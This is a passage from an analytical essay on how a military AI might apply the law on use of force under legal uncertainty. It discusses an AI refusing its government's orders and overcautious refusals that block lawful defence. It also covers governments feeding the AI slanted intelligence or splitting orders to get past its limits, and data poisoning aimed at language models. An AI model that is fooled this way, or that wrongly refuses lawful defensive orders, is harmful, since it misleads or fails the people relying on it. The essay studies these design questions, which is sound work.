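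This favours a low threshold for refusing to attack a neighbour that isn't currently fighting. An illegal strike can start a war that nobody knows how to stop, while a government whose AI refuses can often negotiate or look for better evidence. A state whose cities are under bombardment has much less time for either, so *C* is larger.

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the threshold should be zero, at least for some laws, because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply and because they think legal systems need some disobedience to develop. The first reason also applies in war, since an AI with a threshold of zero would refuse to repel the invasion in the table. The second reason is less persuasive in war, because the people harmed by the disobedience mostly live in another country.

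A government could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting an operation into separate orders. Moving fuel towards the border and photographing the bridges in the next province from a satellite are both lawful. An AI that assessed each order separately might help with everything except the invasion itself. It needs to assess the operation as a whole, which it can do only if it sees enough of the plan.

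### What the probability means if the law has no answer

If Dworkin was right that hard cases almost always have correct answers, a 0.5 probability that a strike is unlawful means the AI doesn't know which answer is correct. A more practical interpretation is that half of a large panel of impartial international lawyers, given all the facts, would call the strike unlawful. Developers could check such estimates against real panels without settling Dworkin's dispute with Hart.

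O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an AI might find a legal question indeterminate, not just difficult. The probabilities that an act is lawful and that it is unlawful would then add up to less than one, and two instructions that sound equivalent can give opposite results. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.3 to an order being lawful, 0.3 to its being unlawful, and 0.4 to the law having no answer. It would carry out the order if instructed to refuse orders that are probably unlawful, but would refuse if instructed to carry out only orders that are probably lawful.

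In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, even the International Court of Justice could not conclude definitively whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote decided it.

Some lawyers would fill a gap in the law with a presumption in favour of the state. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. For the use of force, however, the UN Charter starts from a prohibition and makes self-defence an exception. The International Court of Justice followed this approach in *Oil Platforms*, where it required the United States to prove that Iran had fired the missile that hit an American-flagged tanker, and ruled that it had not. That burden concerned facts, not the meaning of the law, but it is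 a good precedent for an AI that refuses to attack until the government has made its case.

### Following its own reading or predicting a court

The simplest rule is for the AI to act on its own best reading of the law, refusing an action if the probability that it is unlawful exceeds about 0.5. It would refuse to annex the province and agree to repel the invasion. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them, which could destabilise the legal system. The rule is also easy to manipulate in close cases. Suppose the AI thinks the strike on the missile site has a 0.2 probability of being unlawful if the neighbour's president ordered the militia's raid, and 0.8 otherwise. If it considers both versions of the facts equally likely, the overall probability is 0.5, so a little false evidence about who ordered the raid could change its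 decision.

The ministry then sends an intelligence report that convinces the AI there is a 90 per cent chance the president ordered the raid. The probability of unlawfulness falls to 0.26 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the AI approves the strike. With a threshold of 0.1, it would still refuse, even if it were certain that the president gave the order. A low threshold therefore offers some protection against slanted facts, though not against a convincing fake invasion.

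O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the AI to predict how a court would rule, as Holmes's bad man does. This ties the AI's decisions to people who already have authority to interpret the law. But an AI that simply predicted the outcome of a case might count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence, lying in court or persuading the president to issue a pardon. None of these would make its conduct legal, so O'Keefe and colleagues would exclude them from the prediction.

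They compare this to how American federal judges apply state law when the state's own courts have not settled a question. The judges make an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 Supreme Court case, about how the state's highest court would rule. They may consider that court's earlier decisions, but not the possibility that one of its members takes bribes. An AI predicting the legality of a war should likewise ignore its government's veto in the Security Council.

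The larger difficulty is that the case may never reach a court. JUSTICE's *Iraq the pax Americana and the law* (2015) predicted that neither American or British courts nor the International Court of Justice would rule on the invasion of Iraq.

A German court eventually discussed the legality of the Iraq war. Schultz's *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* describes the case of an army major who refused to work on military software because it might support operations in Iraq. A military court demoted him to captain. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him and expressed "grave concerns" about the war under international law. It rejected the argument that old Security Council resolutions authorised the invasion, but the acquittal rested on the major's freedom of conscience rather than on this conclusion. An AI has few court rulings of this kind to learn from.

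Designers could tell the AI to predict how the International Court of Justice would rule if it had jurisdiction and had heard both states. The AI would probably predict a ruling against the strike on the missile site, because the Court takes a narrow view of self-defence. It might also refuse to attack an armed group operating from a country unable to stop it, although several governments consider such attacks lawful. The choice of court therefore largely determines which reading of the law the AI follows.

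Relying on one court also concentrates power. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a single American trial judge might change how every law-following agent behaves, and suggest sending disputes about the law for such agents to panels of judges randomly chosen from around the country. The rule gives some protection against slanted facts if the AI considers what the other state would have told the court. If the AI predicts a ruling from its own ministry's file alone, the court it imagines will be misled as easily as the AI itself.

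### Refusing only manifestly unlawful orders

Armies already have a rule for subordinates who receive doubtful orders. In 1921 a German court convicted two submarine officers of helping their captain attack lifeboats from the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*. Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* sets out the court's reasoning, which later influenced international criminal law. The court reasoned that no military hierarchy could function unless subordinates could assume their orders were legal. This doesn't apply when everyone, including the accused, knows an order is illegal.

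Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains a modern version of the superior orders defence. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* explains that an order excuses the person who carried it out only if they had a legal duty to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Some critics consider the article a retreat from the Nuremberg tribunal's charter, under which superior orders could only reduce a sentence. The Court has given little guidance on what the article means. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, the judges first considered the defence in three pages near the end of an 822-page judgment.

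An AI that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would in effect have a threshold of 0.9 or higher. It would reject the annexation and wrongly block almost nothing, but it would carry out the strike on the missile site. A government planning a conquest would only have to make the illegality less than obvious, perhaps by producing an invitation from a rival government it had secretly set up.

The duty to disobey might not cover the decision to go to war. Grimal and Pollard report in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that American military courts have consistently refused to apply it to that decision. When First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war was illegal, the court did not let him present this defence. He eventually left the army with an other-than-honourable discharge. An opinion article in Stars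 and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US military, applied similar reasoning to the strikes on suspected drug boats. It argued that President Trump had determined that an armed conflict existed, and that troops bore no responsibility for that conclusion.

In *Reforming Military Obedience* (Opinio Juris, 2026), Ellen Nohle considers a harder case. After Trump's threats to take over Greenland, she asks whether American soldiers could have a duty to invade a NATO ally that poses no threat to the United States. An AI that copied existing military practice might refuse to shoot prisoners in Greenland but help conquer the island. To prevent this, its designers would have to state that the duty to refuse also covers illegal wars.

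The reasons for being lenient towards soldiers also apply less well to an AI. Grimal and Pollard point out that most soldiers are not lawyers, and fear of a court martial or of looking like a coward may keep them from disobeying. An AI could consult a complete legal database without feeling either fear. Grimal and Pollard therefore propose "robot rules of engagement" for advanced military AI, under which separate systems would each check one aspect of an order. One might verify the target, while another looks for signs that the commander is acting out of revenge. Their proposal mainly concerns how armies fight, but the same approach could have one system check only whether a war is lawful.

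Nohle would give soldiers a wider right to refuse orders. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Reforming military obedience* (2026), she argues that this would not cripple national defence, because people fight mainly for their comrades and tend to obey even without a legal duty. This reassurance does not extend to AI, because an AI's willingness to refuse depends on its training.

### Acting only when the law is clear

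At the other extreme, the AI could use force only when the order was clearly lawful. It would refuse both the annexation and the strike on the missile site, and the government could not get it to comply merely by finding a professor to defend a broad reading of self-defence. Goldsmith's advice of 7 March 2003 would also have failed this test, because he described a further Security Council resolution as the "safest legal course".

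The rule would also block some uses of force that are probably lawful. In 1976 Israeli commandos flew to Entebbe airport in Uganda without permission and rescued about a hundred hostages from hijackers. Lawyers still disagree about whether the raid was legal. An AI that required clear lawfulness would probably have refused to plan it, even if it thought the raid was 70 per cent likely to be legal.

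An enemy could exploit this caution. In February 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia seized key sites in Crimea, and President Putin at first denied that they were Russian. If Ukraine had relied on an AI that needed clear proof of a foreign attack before helping, the AI might have waited until Russia controlled the peninsula. Ukraine didn't need such proof to act against armed men on its own territory, but an overcautious AI might have missed this.

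Even a small error rate could be disastrous during a real attack. If an AI wrongly refused 2 per cent of lawful defensive orders, it would not try to stop six of 300 incoming missiles. The attacker's AI might have no legal restraint. A government that expected to be attacked would therefore have a good reason not to install the restraint, and one that had installed it might remove it in the first crisis.

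Emil Michael's complaint about having to call Anthropic for exceptions came from a version of this worry. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Michael had asked Dario Amodei whether the company would let Claude help shoot down hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Michael told Pirate Wires that the military would have 90 seconds to act. Anthropic called the claim that officials would need its permission "patently false", and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a different account, involving a nuclear missile and a January meeting.

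Whoever is right about the conversation, the scenario is a better argument against requiring a phone call than against a low legal threshold. Shooting down a missile on its way to your own city is about as clearly lawful as force can be. The AI would mostly be unsure whether the missile was real, and firing an interceptor at a false alarm usually does much less harm than bombing the country that supposedly launched the missile. Firing back is a separate decision, and the AI should need much stronger evidence for it.

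Designers could therefore set a higher threshold of acceptable legal doubt for stopping an attack already under way than for striking a country that might attack later. This would give the government a reason to claim that an attack had begun. The AI would be harder to fool if it could check the claim against its own radar data before applying the higher threshold.

### Extra care before an AI can start a fight

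International lawyers have also begun to consider how careful a state must be before it lets an AI use force without waiting for a person. Suppose a state's armed underwater drones mistake two foreign warships, sailing lawfully past its coast, for attackers and sink them. The UN Charter does not specify whether an honest mistake would make the sinking legal. After a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible if it mistakenly believed an attack was happening. Several other governments appeared to agree.

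One proposal would require the state to act in good faith and take every precaution that a reasonable state would. Before deploying the drones, it should test them to a very high level of confidence, pay friendly hackers to attack them, and see how they behave when they meet a rival's machines. If governments think reasonable care doesn't require these checks, the proposal would have them adopt a higher "abundance of caution" standard that does. Because it caused the harm, the state would also have to show that it had been careful.

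These precautions could prevent many accidental attacks but would delay some useful defences. They would do less to prevent deliberate attacks. A state could test its drones thoroughly and then use them, without any malfunction, in a war it justified by a very wide reading of self-defence. But the higher standard exists because mistakes about starting a war can be catastrophic. The same reason supports a low threshold for caution when the law is in doubt.

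### Referring doubtful orders to people

An AI that is unsure of the law could ask a person, as soldiers already do. Grimal and Pollard cite Australian guidance that tells soldiers to seek clarification of an ambiguous order and, if they cannot get it, to comply with the law of armed conflict. According to Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors*, American naval personnel should consult their command's legal adviser about such questions and avoid reading an order as permission to break the law if another interpretation is reasonable.

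People can also decide not to use force that the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. A soldier may hold back out of mercy, while a machine that follows the rules perfectly might use as much force as they allow. Article 51 likewise gives a state the right to go to war in self-defence but does not require it to. Even if the strike on the missile site were lawful, a person might decide that eleven deaths eight months ago were not worth a war.

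Referring an order to a human does not by itself stop it. If the AI refers the strike to the minister who ordered it, the minister can confirm the order. The minister can then no longer claim that the machine made the decision, but the strike on the neighbour's missile site still goes ahead. If the AI refers too many orders, or attaches a confident recommendation to each, the people who review them may start approving them automatically.

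A workable version would use two thresholds. The AI would carry out orders with a probability of unlawfulness below 0.1, refuse those above 0.9 even if its government insisted, and refer the rest to someone who had not given the order and could reject it. An independent reviewer would therefore consider the strike on the missile site, but the government could still mislead that reviewer with false intelligence. The designers would also have to decide what the AI does if no answer arrives before dawn, and here it should wait because the neighbour has not fired anything.

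## Narrower rules, agreed methods of reading, and limits not stated as law

Thresholds and reviewers help an AI act sensibly when the law is in doubt. States could also try to reduce the doubt by writing more detailed rules or agreeing in advance how an AI should read them. Or the AI's designers could avoid legal terms and tell it, for example, never to be the first to attack across a border.

### More detailed treaties

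In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states do much of the interpretation while drafting a treaty, by defining difficult terms, looking for gaps, and spelling out how the treaty fits with their other obligations. The text should also state the treaty's aims, because an agent given only a list of forbidden acts may find a way around the list that defeats its purpose. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that no treaty can provide for every case.

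States tried a detailed definition of aggression long before AI. In July 1933 the Soviet Union, Poland and six other countries signed a convention in London that defined the aggressor as the first state to do any of five things, such as declaring war, invading or imposing a naval blockade. An annex listed excuses that would not count, including disorder inside the other country. On 17 September 1939 the Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland. It could hardly deny that the invasion met the definition, so it told the Polish ambassador that the Polish state had ceased to exist and that Soviet treaties with Poland had therefore lapsed.

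Koskenniemi would expect a precise rule to shift the argument to another question in this way. But the shift can still help if the remaining arguments are weaker. Warsaw was still holding out when the Soviet army crossed the border, so an AI that took the convention seriously would have had good grounds to refuse.

A detailed definition can also help an attacker. The fifth item in the 1933 definition was supporting armed bands that had formed on a state's own territory and invaded another country. If the militia in the missile-site case had formed in the neighbouring state, that state could be the aggressor for supporting it. Under the Nicaragua ruling, arming rebels is not enough to count as an armed attack, so the more precise 1933 text gives the attacker a better argument than Article 51 does. A state bound by both the 1933 convention and the Charter would have to put the Charter first,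 because Article 103 gives it priority over other treaties, but its lawyers could still cite the convention as a guide to what "armed attack" means.

The UN General Assembly kept more flexibility when it adopted its own definition of aggression in 1974. The definition lists acts such as bombardment and blockade, but treats the first use of force only as initial evidence of aggression. The Security Council may decide otherwise based on other circumstances, including how serious the acts were.

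### The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) already set out international law's standard method for reading treaties. The convention has 116 parties. The United States signed it without ratifying it, but the State Department accepts that it largely restates customary international law.

Article 31 requires a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader must also consider later agreements between the parties, later practice that shows they agree on the meaning, and other relevant rules of international law that bind them. Article 32 lets the reader consult the drafting records, mainly when the meaning is still obscure or the result would be absurd. Article 33 requires the reader to presume that versions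 of a treaty in different languages mean the same and, if they differ, to adopt the meaning that best reconciles them.

If the AI applies this method to the strike on the missile site, the ordinary meaning of "if an armed attack occurs" counts against the strike. The government's lawyers can point to the word "inherent" in the same sentence and argue that the drafters meant to preserve an older and wider right of self-defence. They can add that the equally authentic French text describes a state as the object of an *agression armée*, which might cover an attack that has not yet landed. The Charter's purpose of keeping the peace can support either side.

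Later practice is less evenly balanced because it has to show that the parties agree on a reading. The practice of a few powerful states cannot show this while some 120 others keep declaring that Article 51 is restrictive. The Vienna rules therefore make the wide readings harder to defend, though they don't exclude them all.

Maas and Olasunkanmi think AI agents could apply these rules, but they expect problems with the evidence. Drafting records are often scattered among old conference papers, and those for nearly all Council of Europe treaties are closed. Governments could also plant false evidence of what states have said and done. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a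 third of the time. An agent could be safer if it relied only on an authenticated archive, but the parties would have to agree on what belonged in it.

The duty to consider other rules of international law creates a different problem. In the *Oil Platforms* case, a 1955 treaty between the United States and Iran allowed measures necessary to protect a party's "essential security interests". The International Court of Justice read this clause in light of the general law on the use of force and concluded that it did not justify the American attacks, although it rejected Iran's claim on other grounds. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had used interpretation to replace the treaty it was supposed to apply. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an AI agent consult one other body of law at a time and stop when it finds guidance, so that it does not search all of international law. Its answer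 could then depend on which body of law it consulted first.

Their most important doubt is whether the agent would be impartial. They distinguish the best reading of a treaty, which a neutral judge would reach, from a defensible reading that favours one state. Ideally every state's agents would use the best reading. But government lawyers often argue for defensible ones, and the authors think states are unlikely to deploy agents that give their own interests no weight. Other parties might tolerate small differences of this kind in how each state's agents apply a treaty. But when the treaty is the UN Charter and the question is whether to bomb a neighbour, the authors have conceded much of the objection's second premise.

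### Special rules and a tribunal

The Vienna rules are only defaults, so the parties to a treaty can agree on others. They could give a term a special meaning, or tell their AI agents to treat the conduct of other treaty-following agents as the main evidence of practice. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope this would make the agents' readings converge and protect them from planted documents. It might also spread an early mistake, because each agent that copied it would add to the practice the others followed.

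A treaty could also appoint a tribunal to interpret it. The most promising version would answer hypothetical questions as well as real disputes, so that agents already had rulings to follow when a crisis came. Such a tribunal could have ruled, years before anyone built the missile site, on whether a state may bomb its neighbour eight months after a raid by a militia that the neighbour had armed but not sent. A government planning such a strike would be unlikely to submit the question, but its neighbour would have strong reason to.

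The authors warn that states might withdraw if a tribunal drifted away from what they had intended. They mention the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which took on a larger role in interpreting trade law than its founding treaty had formally given it. The United States objected to its rulings and blocked new appointments, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Governments would probably object even more strongly to a court that ruled on their wars.

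### An experiment in making rules clearer

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Luxi He and colleagues, tested whether better drafting and agreed methods of reading make AI models judge more consistently. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They asked models whether a chatbot's responses in real conversations with users complied with each rule.

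For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of five openly available models disagreed with the others in more than half of a sample of 1,000 conversations. The figure was more than 85 per cent for two rules, one requiring a response to recognise everyone's right to equality and the other requiring it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the readers say a response complies, the score is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). The score is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With twelve readers, one dissenter gives a score of about 0.41.

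To test agreed methods of reading, the researchers had all five models apply the five rules that had divided them most to 5,000 conversations. They told the models to use the same method, and repeated this for twelve methods based on legal ones, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Disagreement was highest, or close to highest, when they specified no method. How much a method helped depended on the rule. Many methods improved agreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few improved it on the rule about humanity's benefit.

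Rewriting the rules had a larger and more consistent effect. The readers were twelve copies of one model, each using a different method of reading, and a smaller model revised the five rules that divided them most. In one version, the smaller model proposed ten revisions at a time, and the researchers kept whichever produced the least disagreement. In another, they trained it with rewards for agreement among the readers and for changing few words. The table shows the average disagreement over the 5,000 conversations, which the researchers had not used to revise the rules.

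| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95 per cent. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings found no substantial change in meaning, but some changes matter. The original rule on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning it. Many of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with torture. Readers could disagree about whether an unrelated response, such as a pancake recipe, meets the original rule, but it clearly meets the revised one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from settling irrelevant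 cases rather than hard ones.

Agreement also does not guarantee correctness, since a rule that every use of force is lawful would score a perfect 0. The researchers acknowledge that their revisions may not match what the rule's authors intended, and they found that changing the method of reading could change the models' judgments of the same conversation. The same models might all reject the strike on the missile site if told to read Article 51 narrowly, and all approve it if told to read it broadly. States would have to choose between these methods, and their disagreement over self-defence is already partly about which method to use.

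### What a computer can prove about a legal rule

For some legal rules, a program can prove that an answer is correct. Heydari and Leowald propose that a language model translate legal texts into a formal language and that a small, separate program check the result. They build on Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, which often state a general rule and then list exceptions. The program uses the general rule if no exception applies, uses the exception if exactly one applies, and reports a conflict if two apply.

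This works well for calculations. Under German law, a one-month period that would end on 31 February ends on the last day of February instead, or on the next working day if that day falls on a weekend or holiday. A checker can prove that a program gets every such date right. Catala has exposed an error in the software France used to calculate family benefits. A military AI could use similar checks to establish whether a Security Council authorisation had expired or a target's coordinates lay inside a demilitarised zone.

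The ban on force and its exceptions seem to fit this structure, but translating them still requires care. In 1991 the coalition that freed Kuwait could rely on both collective self-defence and the Security Council's authorisation. A program that treated these as separate exceptions would report a conflict, even though both permitted the war.

The main limit is open texture. Heydari and Leowald use the example of a constitutional test with five factors, one of which is whether an activity is "economic in nature". Their checker could verify that the AI considered all five factors in the right order, but not that it judged any of them correctly. The missile-site AI would pass such a check, because it addressed whether there had been an armed attack, found an answer that some scholars defend, and drew a valid conclusion. The checker also cannot verify that the language model translated the law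 correctly. Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested a working system against other legal AI.

### Proportionality in armed conflict

Some legal terms are hard to apply by calculation even when the AI knows all the facts. For example, once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule differs from proportionality in self-defence, which concerns the whole response to an attack.

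Even if an AI correctly predicts that bombing a missile site will kill twelve civilians and destroy eight launchers, the law does not specify how many civilian deaths the destruction of a launcher can justify. The value of the launchers also depends on how the rest of the war goes. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, cites a German statement that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. It adds that states often consider it largely impossible to define the conduct that makes a civilian a lawful target. An AI that is too permissive will kill civilians needlessly, but too much caution may leave its own side's soldiers undefended.

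An army can replace the judgment with a number, but somebody still has to decide on strikes above it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American threshold of 30 civilian deaths was clear, but it only determined who made the judgment. Commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any air strike likely to kill more civilians than that. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

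### "Do not attack across a border first"

A limit without legal terms would stop the strike on the missile site more simply. If the AI's instruction is not to attack across a border first, it can see that the neighbour has fired nothing and refuse. The ministry's twelve-page opinion becomes irrelevant, because the instruction doesn't depend on any scholar's view of imminence or self-defence. A capable AI would then have much less material for building a case for war.

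The government would then argue about the remaining words. It could say that the militia's raid was the first attack, as the United States traced its conflict with Iran back through years of militia attacks. It could recognise a breakaway region as a separate state and send troops there at its invitation, as Russia did in 2022. Or it could shut down the neighbour's power grid and deny that this was an attack.

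Designers could close some of these gaps by, for example, forbidding any use of force abroad unless the other state's own armed forces had attacked within the past 72 hours. That would rule out a case based on the militia's raid. False reports of an attack would still be a danger, as they were at Gleiwitz in 1939. The stricter wording would also forbid some uses of force that most people accept, such as the United States helping to free Kuwait, because Iraq had not attacked the United States. An exception for allies would require the AI to decide which states count as allies, whether an ally had been attacked and whether it had asked for help. Further exceptions for operations authorised by the Security Council would make the instruction start to resemble the UN Charter.

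Governments have added exceptions to their own pledges in the same way. India declared in 1999 that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Its official doctrine of 2003 kept the pledge but reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a major biological or chemical attack.

AI developers' published principles use broader tests. For attempts to seize or abuse power, the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 sets out tests of whether someone is gaining or using power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It also encourages Claude to value such checks even where the law does not require them. But one sign of an unfair process is that it evades legal or constitutional limits, so applying the fairness test can still involve disputes about the law. The openness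 test is poorly suited to war, because even a plainly lawful counterattack may depend on surprise.

Several such tests can also conflict. Kolt and colleagues observe that Anthropic's revised constitution is meant to give more guidance on conflicts between values than the original did, and that OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". They think hard questions of priority remain. An elected government that secretly plans to bomb the missile site might pass the accountability test but fail the openness test, and someone would have to decide which mattered more.

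### Whether law is clearer than morality

Defenders of law-following AI claim that law is more precise than morality. This is persuasive if the alternative is a principle such as "be fair", but much less so if it is an instruction not to attack first, which leaves less to argue about than Article 51 despite having no legal status. The experiment with Claude's rules also gives the claim little support. Of the two rules that divided the models most often, the one about equality came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the one about humanity's benefit was an ordinary moral principle. This is weak evidence, because the Declaration states broad principles and its drafters did not write it for courts to enforce. Still, it suggests that a rule's clarity depends more on its drafting than on whether it comes from law.

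Calling a rule a law also doesn't settle how to read it. Lawfare reports that the workshop treated how a law-following AI should interpret law as an open design question, including whether it should prioritize a law's text or its purpose.

Law's procedures for settling disputes are a greater advantage where they exist, but they rarely operate before a war, and a tribunal could interpret a plain instruction as easily as a treaty. The harder question is who has the authority to impose such an instruction. If a company writes it, the government can object, as the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons. A legislature could instead enact the same words as a condition of funding the state's military AI. The instruction would then be law and have an elected body's authority, and the AI could apply it without first deciding what Article 51 of the UN Charter means.
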